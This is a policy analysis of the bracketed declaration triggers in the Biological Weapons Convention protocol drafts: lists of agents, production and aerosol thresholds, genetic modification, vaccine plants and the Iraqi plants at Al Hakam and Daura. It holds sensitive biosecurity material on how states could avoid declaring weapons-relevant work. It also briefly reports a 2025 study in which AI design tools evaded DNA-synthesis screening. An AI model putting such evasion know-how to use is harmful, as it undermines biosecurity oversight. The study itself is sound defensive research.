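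The words "pathogenic strains of" were also in brackets. Many dangerous species have weakened or harmless strains, which laboratories use for teaching and research and as vaccines. Keeping the words would have exempted facilities that handled only harmless strains from this rule, but officials would have needed to know which strains a laboratory held and how dangerous each one was. A strain that is harmless to a healthy adult may be dangerous to someone else. The words also did not fit toxins, which have no strains. Removing them would have made the rule easier to apply but would have led to some unnecessary declarations.

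The first activity on the list was research and development in high-containment (BL-3) areas. This clause would have covered a great deal of ordinary medical research, as well as the small BL-3 laboratories that the composite text's high-containment rule left out. It would have applied even without evidence that a laboratory could produce an agent in quantity or spread it. The entire clause was in brackets.

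The last activity was keeping a culture collection in a BL-3 or BL-4 installation. Other governments have some reason to want to know where collections are, because a collection can supply a weapons programme with its starting material, but most exist to supply hospitals and researchers. Companies regard their strains as valuable property. Rosenberg wrote that the American biological industry was particularly concerned about protecting them, and pointed out that the composite text did not let inspectors take samples on routine visits. Declaring that a collection existed would have revealed little compared with what a catalogue of its contents could have revealed.

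Two further clauses dealt with genetic modification of listed agents and the transfer of their genes to other organisms.

### Production and its bracketed sizes

The production clause was the closest to the combined trigger that several national surveys had favoured. It would have covered any facility that produced a listed agent or toxin with equipment or materials above any one of five limits. The table gives the values still in the August 2000 draft.

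| Equipment or material used for production | Values in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fermenters or bioreactors (vessels for growing microorganisms or cells), total internal volume | 10, 25, 50 or 100 litres |
| Continuous fermenters, rate of flow | 2 litres an hour |
| Chemical reaction vessels or recovery equipment, total internal volume | 10, 50 or 100 litres |
| Fertilised eggs used in a year | 1,000 or 2,000 |
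| Tissue culture or other growth medium used in a year | 100, 1,000 or 2,500 litres |

The number of facilities that meet the fermenter test could depend heavily on the size limit. A hypothetical country might have ten facilities that grow listed agents, with fermenters of 5, 12, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 300 and 2,000 litres. Nine would meet the test with a limit of 10 litres, six with 25 litres, four with 50 litres and two with 100 litres. The two largest plants meet the test at all of these limits, so the choice among them affects only how many research laboratories and pilot plants are included.

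Real countries might have had quite different distributions. The survey results that Pearson compiled in 1997 gave the number of Italian and Dutch facilities that combined production with listed agents, but did not sort them by equipment size. Delegations arguing for 25 litres over 50 therefore had little published evidence of how many sites the lower figure would add.

Changing one limit might also have made no difference, because a facility would have had to declare if it exceeded any one of the five. For example, a laboratory that filled a 20-litre fermenter once a fortnight would have used 520 litres of growth medium a year. It would have been below a fermenter limit of 50 litres. But if the medium counted towards the annual limit, as the wording suggests, the laboratory would still have had to declare under an annual limit of 100 litres, though not under one of 1,000 litres. A delegation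 that secured a generous fermenter limit could have lost most of the benefit by accepting a strict limit for growth medium or recovery equipment.

The draft referred to "any fermenter(s)" with a given total internal volume, which could have meant either the combined volume of all the vessels or the full capacity of each one. A laboratory with five 10-litre fermenters would have reached a limit of 50 litres under the first reading but remained well below it under the second. The combined reading was safer, because otherwise a facility could have avoided declaration by buying several small vessels.

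Negotiators had also not decided whether the limits applied to "one or more" agents or to "any single" agent. A laboratory that used 600 eggs to grow one listed virus and 600 to grow another would have exceeded a limit of 1,000 under the first wording but not the second. A third bracketed phrase would have counted production only if its purpose was recovery, meaning separating the agent or toxin from the material in which it grew. This would have excluded a laboratory that grew a culture, took measurements and destroyed it, but it would have made the trigger depend on intention, which outsiders cannot easily check.

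A change since 1999 had widened the clause by adding extraction to cultivation and synthesis in the draft definition of production, so the clause covered toxins taken directly from plants or animals.

### Two versions of the aerosol clause

An aerosol is a cloud of fine particles or droplets. Aerosols are relevant because they can infect many people at once when inhaled, but scientists also need them to study how diseases such as tuberculosis spread and to test vaccines. The British survey had found few facilities that worked with aerosols of any kind, so even a broad clause on aerosol work with listed agents would probably have added little to the British total.

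The August 2000 draft had two versions of the aerosol trigger. The broader one covered intentional release of a listed agent or toxin as an aerosol, and any other work with such an aerosol, in a test chamber of any size, in the open air, or by application to an animal's airways. The narrower version covered only intentional release in a chamber designed for explosive tests, or in any other test chamber of at least five cubic metres.

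The narrower version would have spared medical researchers who expose a few animals in small equipment, but it left out open-air work entirely. A state might have had to declare a test in a large sealed room but not one in a field, even though an outdoor test gives more evidence of whether an agent could work as a weapon. The defence trigger might have covered an outdoor test, but only if the government acknowledged that it was part of a defence programme. Negotiators could have fixed this by adding open-air work to the narrower version without bringing back the small chambers.

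Neither version covered simulants, although the draft's general definition of aerobiology did.

### What Tóth chose

In the composite text, Tóth chose to require declarations only for specified kinds of work with listed agents and toxins, rather than for any work with them. According to Pearson and colleagues, a state would have had to declare a facility if this work involved specified production and recovery features, certain forms of genetic engineering or certain kinds of aerosol release. Tóth also settled the disputed equipment sizes at capacities that Pearson and colleagues called "reasonable compromises", though their evaluation does not give the figures.

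Their summary mentions neither research in high containment nor culture collections, so Tóth seems to have dropped both. If so, a BL-3 laboratory could have studied a listed agent for years without having to make a declaration, as long as it did none of the specified work and had no part in a defence programme. A large collection of dangerous strains in an ordinary BL-3 building could also have gone undeclared.

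Limiting the trigger to activities such as producing an agent in quantity or releasing it into the air was sensible, because these are much less common in public health than studying or storing an agent. However, a government could have collected strains and trained staff for a weapons programme before this rule required it to declare anything.

### The exemption for diagnosis and testing

The August 2000 draft also had a paragraph of exemptions, all of it in brackets. A state would not have declared a facility under this trigger if the facility worked with listed agents only for certain purposes:

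- diagnosing human, animal or plant disease;
- treating patients or carrying out "prophylactic activities", meaning measures to prevent disease;
- testing food or water for hygiene;
- testing whether vaccines, antimicrobial drugs and some related products worked.

Further brackets inside the paragraph would have added the detection and identification of agents, and some testing of pesticides.

The case for exempting hospitals was strong. Hospitals do not choose which diseases their patients bring in, and other governments would have learned almost nothing about weapons from a form filed each time a hospital found a listed bacterium. The exemption would have mattered most where listed diseases are common. Without it, a poor country with frequent outbreaks of plague or anthrax might have had to declare many small clinics, while a rich country without such outbreaks declared none.

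But the need for the exemption depended on the rest of the trigger. If "any activities" had counted, the exemption would have excluded many irrelevant laboratories, as a similar exclusion probably did in the Nordic survey. Once Tóth limited the trigger to specified work, few hospitals would have met it anyway, since they do not need large fermenters or aerosol chambers to diagnose patients. The exemption would then have most benefited facilities that had such equipment and could describe their purpose as diagnosis or testing. Some of these would have been test kit manufacturers, but they would also have had much of the capability that the trigger was meant to reveal.

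Vaccine testing is the best example of work that could have met the broader aerosol clause but still been exempt because of its purpose. To test a vaccine, scientists may vaccinate animals and then expose them to the disease, sometimes as an aerosol. The American Project Jefferson involved a modified anthrax strain. Making the strain was a separate step that should have counted as genetic modification, but a government could have stretched the exemption by arguing that the whole project was a vaccine test.

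The words "prophylactic activities" posed a similar risk. Negotiators probably meant vaccination campaigns and similar public health work, but Article I of the Convention also lists "prophylactic" purposes among the peaceful ones, and a government could have applied the term to almost any research on preventing disease. A narrower phrase, such as "giving vaccines or medicines to patients", would have worked just as well for legitimate clinics.

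The word "only" narrowed the exemption for diagnostic work, but its effect depended on what counted as one facility, and the draft definition still allowed two readings. Suppose a hospital had a diagnostic laboratory on the ground floor and a research group upstairs that produced a listed agent above the size limit. If the building was one facility, its work was not only diagnostic, and the state would have had to declare the whole building. If each floor was a separate facility, the state would have declared the research group and left out the diagnostic laboratory.

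Treating the two groups separately would not have hidden the research group, as long as the government reported it honestly. But the groups might have shared freezers, equipment and staff, and the declaration would have described only part of what was available to them. An official checking the form from abroad could not have told whether the ground floor was used only for diagnosis. Tóth's text helped a little by defining "facility" separately for declarations and for investigations, so investigators could have worked to a different boundary from the one on the declaration form.

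The Group could have based a better exemption on its own draft definition of a "diagnostic facility", which covered one that "tests only samples" to diagnose disease or to look for contamination in food, water, soil or air. That definition describes what the staff do, which a visitor has some chance of checking, whereas the exemption relied mainly on why they did it. An exemption based on testing samples would have exempted ordinary hospital laboratories but not aerosol experiments on animals.

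### The case for a list

The main advantage of a list is clarity. A laboratory director may not know whether an organism is "relevant to the Convention", but will normally know its name. The director can compare the freezer inventory with the annex, and a government can send the same annex to every university and company. If an undeclared laboratory later publishes a paper on a listed agent, other governments can at least ask why it was not declared.

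A list also sets the same standard for every country, which would have suited the ten countries that had called for uniform triggers. Officials might have interpreted a term such as "dangerous pathogens" strictly in one country and loosely in another, and each could have defended its choice.

The same wording would still have burdened countries differently, because a country's declarations would have depended on which diseases its scientists studied and how large its industry was. The years of argument over "work with" also show that a clear list of agents does not help much if the list of activities is vague. These are reasons to draft the rest of the trigger carefully, but a rule that named no agents would be no clearer.

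### Agents that are not on the list

The most obvious objection is that a violator could choose an agent that is not on the list. No annex can name every organism that might cause harm, and scientists discover or create new ones. A violator could even use the published list to see which agents to avoid if it doesn't want to make a declaration under this trigger.

Defenders of the list could reply that it was only one part of the system. The defence, BL-4 and vaccine triggers did not depend on whether an agent was listed, and the Executive Council could have considered additions to the list. It would also have remained illegal for a state to hold an unlisted agent for hostile purposes, and another state could have requested an investigation.

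This reply shows that an unlisted weapon would still have been unlawful, but not that anyone would have noticed one. The statement that the list was not exhaustive created no duty to declare unlisted agents. A modest production laboratory outside the defence programme, working on an unlisted pathogen without high containment, could have avoided every trigger without breaking a reporting rule. Negotiators would have had to accept this gap or adopt a trigger based on production or danger in general, which would again have covered hundreds of irrelevant sites.

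In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, one of a family of chemicals that the chemical treaty's schedules did not then name. The treaty still prohibited its use as a weapon, because the ban was written to cover toxic chemicals according to their purpose. But states had no duty to declare Novichoks as scheduled chemicals until members added them to the schedules, in a decision of November 2019 that took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. These were the first additions since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

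### The list as the edge of the ban

The other objection, which Tóth had already met in 1997, was that governments and scientists might come to treat the annex as a complete list of what the Convention prohibited.

The legal reply is convincing because the composite text kept the Convention's test of purpose. A list could not have replaced that test because, according to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, "no purely scientific definition of prohibited items is possible". Governments still use indicative lists for export controls, as does the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates such controls. A country can require a licence to export a named pathogen without implying that its scientists may turn an unnamed one into a weapon.

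The practical worry is stronger, because officials with limited time tend to check what the form covers. After twenty years of declarations, they might have learned a great deal about the listed agents and little about anything else, even if every lawyer involved understood that the ban was wider. Regular review of the list would have reduced this risk but not removed it.

### Lists and functions since 2024

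American rules on biological research have moved away from relying on lists alone. Until May 2025, federal policy on research that others could misuse applied to 15 named agents and toxins and to seven kinds of experiment. A replacement policy was about to widen the range of agents considerably when President Trump ordered another rewrite on 5 May. His order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" by its possible results, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, rather than by a list of species.

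The same change is under way for companies that make DNA to order, which screen orders against genetic sequences from regulated agents. A federal framework issued in 2024 was to extend this screening in October 2026 to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whichever organism they came from. The May 2025 order told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days.

In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of proteins of concern so that screening software, which compares sequences with known ones, missed many of them. The software's developers then updated it, and it detected most of the redesigned versions, though not all. The researchers tested this on computers and did not make the proteins.

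This is a strong argument for adding functions to lists, but a weaker one for replacing lists in a declaration trigger. A DNA company can run software on the sequence in every order, while a government official compiling declarations has a questionnaire and perhaps a few hundred replies. If the question is whether an organism might become more dangerous, the answer depends on a scientist's prediction, and two honest laboratories may predict differently. A government that wants to avoid a declaration can also choose the prediction that doesn't require one.

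The August 2000 draft combined a list of agents with criteria for what a facility did with them. Its production and aerosol clauses could have worked with a longer or shorter list, but the draft had no way to cover an unlisted organism with similar properties. A short clause covering organisms that a laboratory already knew to be as dangerous as a listed agent would have narrowed that gap. Because the clause would have relied on existing knowledge, officials would not have had to guess how an experiment might turn out.

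## Genetic modification

A list of agents names organisms as scientists knew them when negotiators wrote it. Genetic modification can change a listed organism or give some of its properties to an unlisted one. Judging by their drafts, delegations worried about changes such as greater antibiotic resistance, an altered immune response and harder diagnosis. Drugs, vaccines and tests that work on the ordinary organism might fail on an altered one. Former Biopreparat scientists had already described Soviet work on drug-resistant strains.

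By the 1990s, genetic modification was a routine technique. Modified bacteria had been producing insulin for diabetics since the early 1980s, and university biologists altered genes to find out what they did. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's August 2000 draft defined genetic modification as "arranging and manipulating nucleic acids", the molecules that carry genetic information, to make new molecules or to give an organism new or changed characteristics. This definition covered insulin production as well as weapons work. If genetic modification had been enough by itself to require a declaration, 600 to 700 sites in Canada alone would have had to declare.

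Negotiators combined genetic modification with other conditions. In March 1997 the BWC Ad Hoc Group had a bracketed (not yet agreed) trigger for facilities that did genetic modification, "not necessarily on listed agents", and had a BL-3 or BL-4 laboratory on site. Further bracketed words would have limited the trigger to work meant "to enhance pathogenicity and virulence". Without this limit, a research institute might have had to declare harmless genetic work simply because it had a BL-3 laboratory on the same site, but applying the limit would have required officials to decide what the scientists intended.

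### Material, transfer or result

By August 2000, the trigger for listed agents contained two clauses on genetic modification. Depending on which bracketed words negotiators kept, a state's duty to declare could have been based on the material a laboratory altered, the transfer of genetic sequences from one organism to another, or the result of the change.

If negotiators had deleted all the bracketed endings of the modification clause, the material test would have remained. It would have required a state to declare any facility that modified a genetic sequence of a listed agent, or a sequence coding for a listed toxin. A laboratory director could have applied this rule from ordinary records, which show what organism the staff used and whether they altered it. The rule was broad because the change did not have to be harmful. A group would have had to declare if it weakened a listed bacterium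 to make a vaccine or marked one to make it easier to see. The number of declarations could still have been small. In Italy, only 21 sites did any genetic modification, so at most 21 could have met the material test.

The material test would have been weaker if negotiators had kept the words "pathogenic strains" in the trigger. A laboratory that began with a harmless strain could have argued that its early work did not meet the test, even if it intended to make the strain dangerous.

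A transfer test was necessary because a listed agent's harmful property could end up in an organism that was not on the list. A test based on transfer alone would have covered much vaccine research, because some vaccines carry a fragment of a dangerous organism's genetic material inside a milder one. Both versions of the August 2000 transfer clause avoided this by also requiring a harmful result. One version applied when a sequence for a "pathogenicity/virulence factor", which helps an organism cause disease, produced a recipient with "increased" harmful properties. The other applied to any sequence from a listed agent, but only if the recipient acquired harmful properties "characteristic of" listed agents or toxins, or made a listed toxin easier to produce. An organism that became more dangerous in a new way would have met the "increased" wording but perhaps not the "characteristic of" wording.

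The modification clause had two bracketed endings, each of which made the trigger depend on the result of the modification. One covered changes that "would increase" an agent's ability to cause disease or make a toxin easier to produce. The other covered a change that "creates or results in" certain properties, including greater resistance to antibiotics, greater stability and altered recognition by the immune system. Either ending would have excluded much harmless work, but the second would still have included some vaccine research because it covered both increases and decreases in immune recognition.

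The wording "would increase" requires a laboratory to predict the effect of a modification, whereas "results in" applies only if the effect has been found. Under "results in", a laboratory that altered a listed agent and never tested the effect would have had nothing to report, while one that tested and found the effect would have had to make a declaration. This gives scientists a small incentive not to test.

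The material test was the best of these options for declarations. Its main drawback was that vaccine researchers would have had to fill out some extra forms. The result test would have avoided that paperwork, but a government could have defended almost any omission by saying that its scientists had expected no harm or found none.

### Organisms that were not on the list

The BWC Ad Hoc Group's early 2000 draft still had a separate clause, entirely in brackets, for modification of any biological agent, listed or not. It applied only to work inside a BL-3 facility, which was narrower than the 1997 condition of having such a laboratory on site. The clause covered modification "to enhance" an organism's harmfulness, stability or resistance to antibiotics and disinfection, and modification that altered its range of hosts, route of infection or ease of diagnosis. It therefore depended on intention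 for the first group of properties and on the actual result for the second, a difference negotiators may not have noticed.

The composite text's triggers, as Pearson and colleagues summarised them, include no such clause. Tóth used genetic modification in two places and tied it to listed agents in both. The high-containment rule, with its limit of 100 square metres, covered modification of any listed agent or toxin. This looks like the material test, since the summary mentions no harmful result. The rule for listed agents covered only "certain forms of genetic engineering", but apparently at facilities of any size or containment level.

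Pearson and his co-authors do not list those forms. They were presumably narrower than "any modification", because otherwise the genetic part of the high-containment rule would have added nothing. If so, a large BL-3 laboratory that weakened a listed bacterium would have had to declare, while a small one doing the same work might not have. A small laboratory that made the bacterium more harmful would probably have had to declare under the rule for listed agents. This division was reasonable for listed organisms, but the composite text had no genetic trigger for unlisted ones.

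### Five published results

The table applies the drafts to five results published between 2001 and 2025, on the assumption that the Protocol's list included some of the toxins but none of the viruses.

| Published result | Material: any change to a listed agent or toxin | Transfer from a listed agent, with a harmful result | Result: harmful change to a listed agent or toxin | Early 2000 clause: any agent, inside BL-3 |
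|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mousepox virus, 2001 | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Poliovirus made from sequence data, 2002 | No | No | No | No |
| 1918 influenza virus, reconstructed in 2005 | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Toxins redesigned on a computer, 2025 | Only if a computer file counted | No | No | No |

The mousepox result is the most awkward for the Protocol. Researchers in Canberra were looking for a way to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile. In February 2001, the month of the Ad Hoc Group's last session before the composite text, they reported that their altered virus had unexpectedly killed mice with natural resistance to mousepox and many vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but other scientists immediately asked whether a similar change could make a human disease more dangerous.

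The mousepox virus was unlisted, and the added genetic material did not come from a listed agent, so no version of the August 2000 clauses would have applied. The early 2000 clause might not have applied either, even if the work took place at BL-3, because the researchers had not altered the virus "to enhance" its harmfulness, and a virus that kills resistant mice has not clearly changed its host range. If the early 2000 clause had covered any modification that *resulted in* greater harmfulness, and had dropped the BL-3 condition, Australia would have had to declare the work once the researchers knew the virus had become more harmful.

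Under a rule based on prediction, whether the work had to be declared would have depended on whom the government asked. The researchers had not expected the virus to become so lethal, but two other virologists in Canberra argued in print later that year that they could have predicted it.

### Copies and reconstructions

In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Poliovirus was an unlikely candidate for the Protocol's list because a good vaccine exists, but making a listed virus the same way would have exposed a gap in the drafting. The August 2000 definition of genetic modification required new molecules or new or changed characteristics. A faithful copy has the same sequence as the original, so a laboratory that made one could have argued under this definition that it had modified nothing.

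Other triggers might still have covered the laboratory. It would have had to declare if it worked at BL-4 or grew a listed virus in equipment above the production limits, but a small research group might not have met either condition. Adding "or creation" after "modification" would have closed the gap with little extra burden, because very few laboratories were making whole viruses in this way.

A test based on results needs a baseline, and neither the August 2000 draft nor the earlier draft specified one. When American scientists reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in 2005, they found it far more lethal to mice than modern human influenza. It was no more dangerous than the virus that had circulated in 1918, but nobody had been at risk from that virus for decades. Whether the reconstruction counts as an "increase" therefore depends on the baseline.

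### Designs produced with AI

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models to design the complete genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. None of the drafting options in the table would have required a declaration of this work. This was the right outcome, because the Protocol concerned organisms that harm people, animals or plants. Under the broadest version of the 1997 trigger, a facility with a BL-3 laboratory on site might have had to declare the work anyway.

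A harmful virus designed in the same way would be much harder to classify. The material test assumes that a scientist starts with a listed agent and changes it, but an AI model can produce a sequence without any single starting organism. The transfer test depends on a sequence coming "from" a listed agent. If a model was trained on the genomes of many organisms, including some on the list, its output may resemble several of them and match none. Officials could compare the new sequence with known ones, but they would have to agree on how similar it must be to count as a copy. A result test that did not depend on the list would classify the organism solely by what it does.

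Microsoft and its partners did their toxin research entirely on computers, which raises the question of when a design must be declared. The August 2000 definition referred to manipulating nucleic acids, which most readers would take to mean the physical molecules. On that reading, a laboratory could have designed thousands of variants of a listed toxin without a declaration, and would have had to declare only once it made the genetic material for one of them. This is a sensible starting point for a facility trigger, because a digital design need not be tied to any particular site.

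### Defining research by its expected result

The United States has now adopted a rule of the kind attempted in the early 2000 clause. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, described the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy governs federal funding rather than treaty declarations, but it raises the same problem of definition.

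The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, and that could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, making immunisation against it less effective, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. Because the definition covers outcomes that are achieved as well as those that are sought, research can still meet it when the result was unexpected.

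The mousepox work could have met this definition once the researchers saw the result, although they might have argued that a mouse virus posed no significant danger to society. The 1918 virus would fit the outcome for extinct agents without any argument about a baseline, but poliovirus would not fit because it has not yet been eradicated.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition. An independent body must review a second category, "potential" dangerous research, before an agency can fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the full definition, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours, far sooner than the Protocol's annual declarations would have required.

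The policy treats AI design much as the August 2000 definition would have. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign institution, person or country of concern is involved. However, the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also noted that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. An interagency group will monitor developments instead.

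Writing the definition took much longer than planned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the executive order of 5 May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The order came one day before that policy was due to take effect, when institutions had already prepared for it. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

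Agencies then had 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, so there is little evidence yet on whether different laboratories classify the same experiment the same way. The penalties may make honest classification harder. A scientist who answers yes may lose the project, while one who fails to recognise and report dangerous research may lose federal funding for up to five years. Under the Protocol, answering yes would have led to a form and perhaps a visit, so a laboratory would have had less reason to distort its prediction.

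Britain's rules on the contained use of genetically modified organisms also rely on prediction. Laboratories must assess a project's risk beforehand and place it in one of four classes. They must notify the regulator of work above the lowest class and get its consent before starting work in the two highest. This is workable because specialists can question the assessment and inspect the laboratory. The Protocol's organisation would have received only the government's conclusion, and no declaration if the government had decided that the work did not need to be declared.

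American safety rules are also moving away from using technique to determine which research they cover. NIH's *Request for Comment* proposes to replace its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids with a policy on research involving biohazards, whether or not that research involves genetic modification.

The July 2026 policy also contains something close to a declaration trigger. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous research they carry out with other funds. Those reports will show how many institutions think their research meets a definition based on results, but the government may treat the reports as confidential business information.

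## Vaccine plants and other production facilities

A state that wants to use an organism against an army or a city has to grow it in large quantities, and the Protocol's production triggers concerned factories where this could happen. By February 2000, delegations broadly agreed that states should declare vaccine plants, but were still arguing about which ones. They had not agreed that states should declare factories that grew microorganisms for other products, and the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft still had that entire trigger in brackets.

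### Why vaccine plants came first

Making reliable biological weapons took an industrial effort. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, gave the example of a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas that produced bacteria for American weapons before 1969. That plant and the one that filled the munitions together had an initial workforce of 858 and needed two million gallons of water a day and five megawatts of electricity. Meselson and his colleagues also warned that a state or a terrorist group could make crude but very dangerous weapons with far less. A production trigger was therefore much more useful against a programme meant to supply armed forces than against one meant for sabotage or assassination.

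Many agents lose strength in storage, so instead of keeping a stockpile, a government may prefer to keep a plant ready and start it up when war threatens. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had this role. In peacetime a standby plant needs a lawful product, and vaccines are a good choice. Most vaccine makers of the 1990s grew the organism that causes the disease, or a weakened form of it. Their staff knew how to handle pathogens, their buildings usually had some containment, and their equipment could grow organisms in large volumes.

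Antibiotic factories often have much bigger fermenters than vaccine plants, but the moulds and bacteria they grow are harmless, so they do not need the same containment or expertise. Governments could also list vaccine plants more easily, because they had usually licensed the plants' products.

### Which vaccine plants

In March 1997, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft covered plants that produced vaccines "for the protection of humans", with several bracketed additions and limits. Read most narrowly, it covered only plants that made licensed human vaccines against listed agents and were above a certain capacity and level of containment. Few countries would have had such plants, since companies had little reason to sell vaccines against most of the listed agents.

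Limiting the trigger to vaccines against listed agents would have defeated much of its purpose. Outsiders needed to know about a plant's equipment and its staff's skills, whichever vaccine it made, because a plant that makes measles vaccine can be as easy to convert to weapons production as one that makes anthrax vaccine.

A trigger based on licensed vaccines was convenient because a regulator could supply the list, but armed forces sometimes use vaccines that no regulator has approved for the public. By February 2000 the draft also covered human vaccines "for public use or for armed forces". A plant that made only trial batches could still have fallen outside this trigger.

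In 1997, animal vaccines were in brackets, meaning negotiators had not agreed to include them. Leaving them out would have spared many veterinary institutes from filing a declaration, but some of these institutes grow dangerous viruses on a large scale under high containment. The 2000 draft included animal vaccines for "public sale", with the words "or use" still in brackets. If negotiators had deleted those two words, the trigger might not have covered a state plant that gave its vaccine to farmers for free.

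The same draft set no minimum size for vaccine plants, so an institute that made a few thousand doses a year would have had to declare unless a bracketed condition about containment excluded it. The draft covered only plants that produced the active ingredient, so a company that bought vaccine in bulk and bottled it would not have had to declare.

The 1997 vaccine trigger also included plant inoculants, in brackets, although these crop treatments are usually closer to fertilisers than to vaccines. There was a reason to cover them under some trigger, since the United States had once stockpiled fungi for use against rice and wheat, as Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky noted. Negotiators later moved inoculants to the trigger for other production and then disagreed about how to define them. One bracketed definition in the 2000 draft included mixtures that "cause disease in plants", while the alternative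 covered only mixtures that improve crops. Under the second definition, a factory making a crop pathogen would not have counted as an inoculant facility, although the trigger for listed agents might have covered it.

### Factories that made something else

The 1997 draft contained two very different triggers for other producers. The first would have covered plants with large fermenters and a long list of protective features, such as filtered exhaust air and airtight seals, or certain other technical characteristics. This would have identified plants that were ready to handle pathogens. The second was easier to apply but much broader, covering any plant that used fermentation to make medicines, antibiotics or "other microbial products in closed systems".

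By February 2000 the trigger covered medicines other than vaccines, diagnostic reagents, and biocontrol agents or plant inoculants. To be declarable, a plant also had to exceed one of several size limits. The proposed fermenter limit was either 30 or 300 litres, and the limit for growth medium was 10,000 litres a year. These limits were mostly higher than those for production of listed agents, which makes sense for plants whose normal products are harmless. Bracketed text would have restricted the trigger to production under high containment or in equipment designed to prevent releases.

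The draft then exempted waste treatment and plants that produced only certain goods, including soap, detergents, fertilisers, and food or drink for people or animals. Most of these exemptions did little harm because the trigger did not cover such goods anyway. The list also included "pharmaceuticals" in brackets, which would have mattered far more because the trigger's first category consisted of preparations to prevent or treat disease, which are pharmaceuticals by any ordinary definition. Keeping the word would have removed most of that category and left mainly diagnostic reagents and products for crops.

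### Two levels of reporting in the composite text

Tóth combined the separate triggers for vaccines and other products into one rule. According to Pearson and colleagues, it would have required states to declare the production of vaccines, other microorganisms and biological control agents "under specified circumstances". Their evaluation describes the combination as useful but does not give the circumstances or the size limits.

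A further paragraph would have required states to give only general information about certain plants that made microbial products for public sale, and would have exempted those plants from random visits by the Protocol's organisation. Brugger's example was companies making drugs and antibiotics. The exemption was to last until at least the first review conference, due within five years of the Protocol's entry into force. That conference would have considered whether to open the plants to visits. If it failed to agree, the exemption would presumably have continued, so states that wanted visits would have had to persuade the others again.

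This arrangement was defensible because drug factories were numerous and most had no experience with dangerous organisms. A new organisation limited to 90 random visits a year could have made better use of them elsewhere. The general information would still have put the factories on record, and another government could have requested an investigation if it had evidence of a violation.

The history of the Soviet programme is an argument against this exemption. Former Biopreparat officials have said that its plans for wartime production included factories that made antibiotics in peacetime. Such a factory would have received the least scrutiny of any declared site despite having the largest equipment. Exempting only small plants, or plants that foreign drug regulators already inspected, would have reduced the number of visits with less risk.

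### Testing the rules on Iraq

Iraq is the best test of the production triggers because United Nations inspectors eventually worked out what it had done at two very different plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM's reports to the Council, especially the one of October 1995, describe the history of both plants.

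In 1988 Iraq began building Al Hakam, a weapons plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that it later passed off as an animal-feed factory. The feed was single-cell protein (dried microorganisms), and Iraq also produced a biological pesticide there after the 1991 Gulf War. The other plant, at Daura in Baghdad, was a real vaccine factory that a French company had built in the early 1980s to make foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock. The weapons programme took it over in autumn 1990 and produced botulinum toxin there until the war.

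The table shows which production rules would have required a declaration if the Protocol had been in force and Iraq had given only these civilian purposes on its forms.

| Rule | Al Hakam, as a feed plant | Al Hakam, as a pesticide plant | Daura, as a livestock vaccine plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1997: human vaccines only | No | No | No |
| March 1997: human and animal vaccines | No | No | Yes, unless another bracketed limit excluded it |
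| March 1997: large fermenters with many protective features | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |
| March 1997: microbial products made in closed systems | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| February 2000: animal vaccines for public sale | No | No | Yes, if the vaccine was sold |
| February 2000: other production | No | Yes, unless a containment condition excluded it | No |
| Composite text | Perhaps, with general information only | Yes, if it met the specified conditions | Probably |

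Al Hakam shows a weakness in the later drafts because its cover story, animal feed production, matched an exemption. The 2000 trigger exempted plants that worked "exclusively" on animal feed or other exempt goods, so Al Hakam's pesticide production would have removed this excuse. Some of the plant's fermenters held more than 1,000 litres, well over either proposed limit. But if negotiators had kept the bracketed words about containment, Iraq might have been able to leave the plant undeclared because its containment was weak.

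Iraq's real work at both plants would also have met the separate trigger for producing listed agents. Failing to declare that work would have breached the Protocol, but Iraq could hardly have been expected to declare it. The production triggers were useful because a violator might declare a plant under them and give an innocent explanation for it.

Under the 1997 format, a production plant would have reported its location, funding, staff numbers, total fermenter capacity, high-containment rooms and any listed equipment. It would also have listed its products and the average quantities it had made in the previous year. Specialists could then have compared Al Hakam's reported feed output with the plant's size and asked why Iraq had put a feed factory there. UN inspectors had similar doubts about whether the business made sense. Under the composite text's lighter rule, a plant might not have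 had to report much of this detail.

Daura's declaration would have looked much more ordinary, and it would have been accurate for most of the plant's life. Other governments would have learned from it that Iraq had a vaccine factory with good containment and a certain capacity, which is useful to know before a war. It would not have revealed the takeover. The form for 1990 was not due until 30 April 1991, after the programme had moved into the plant, made its toxin and stopped.

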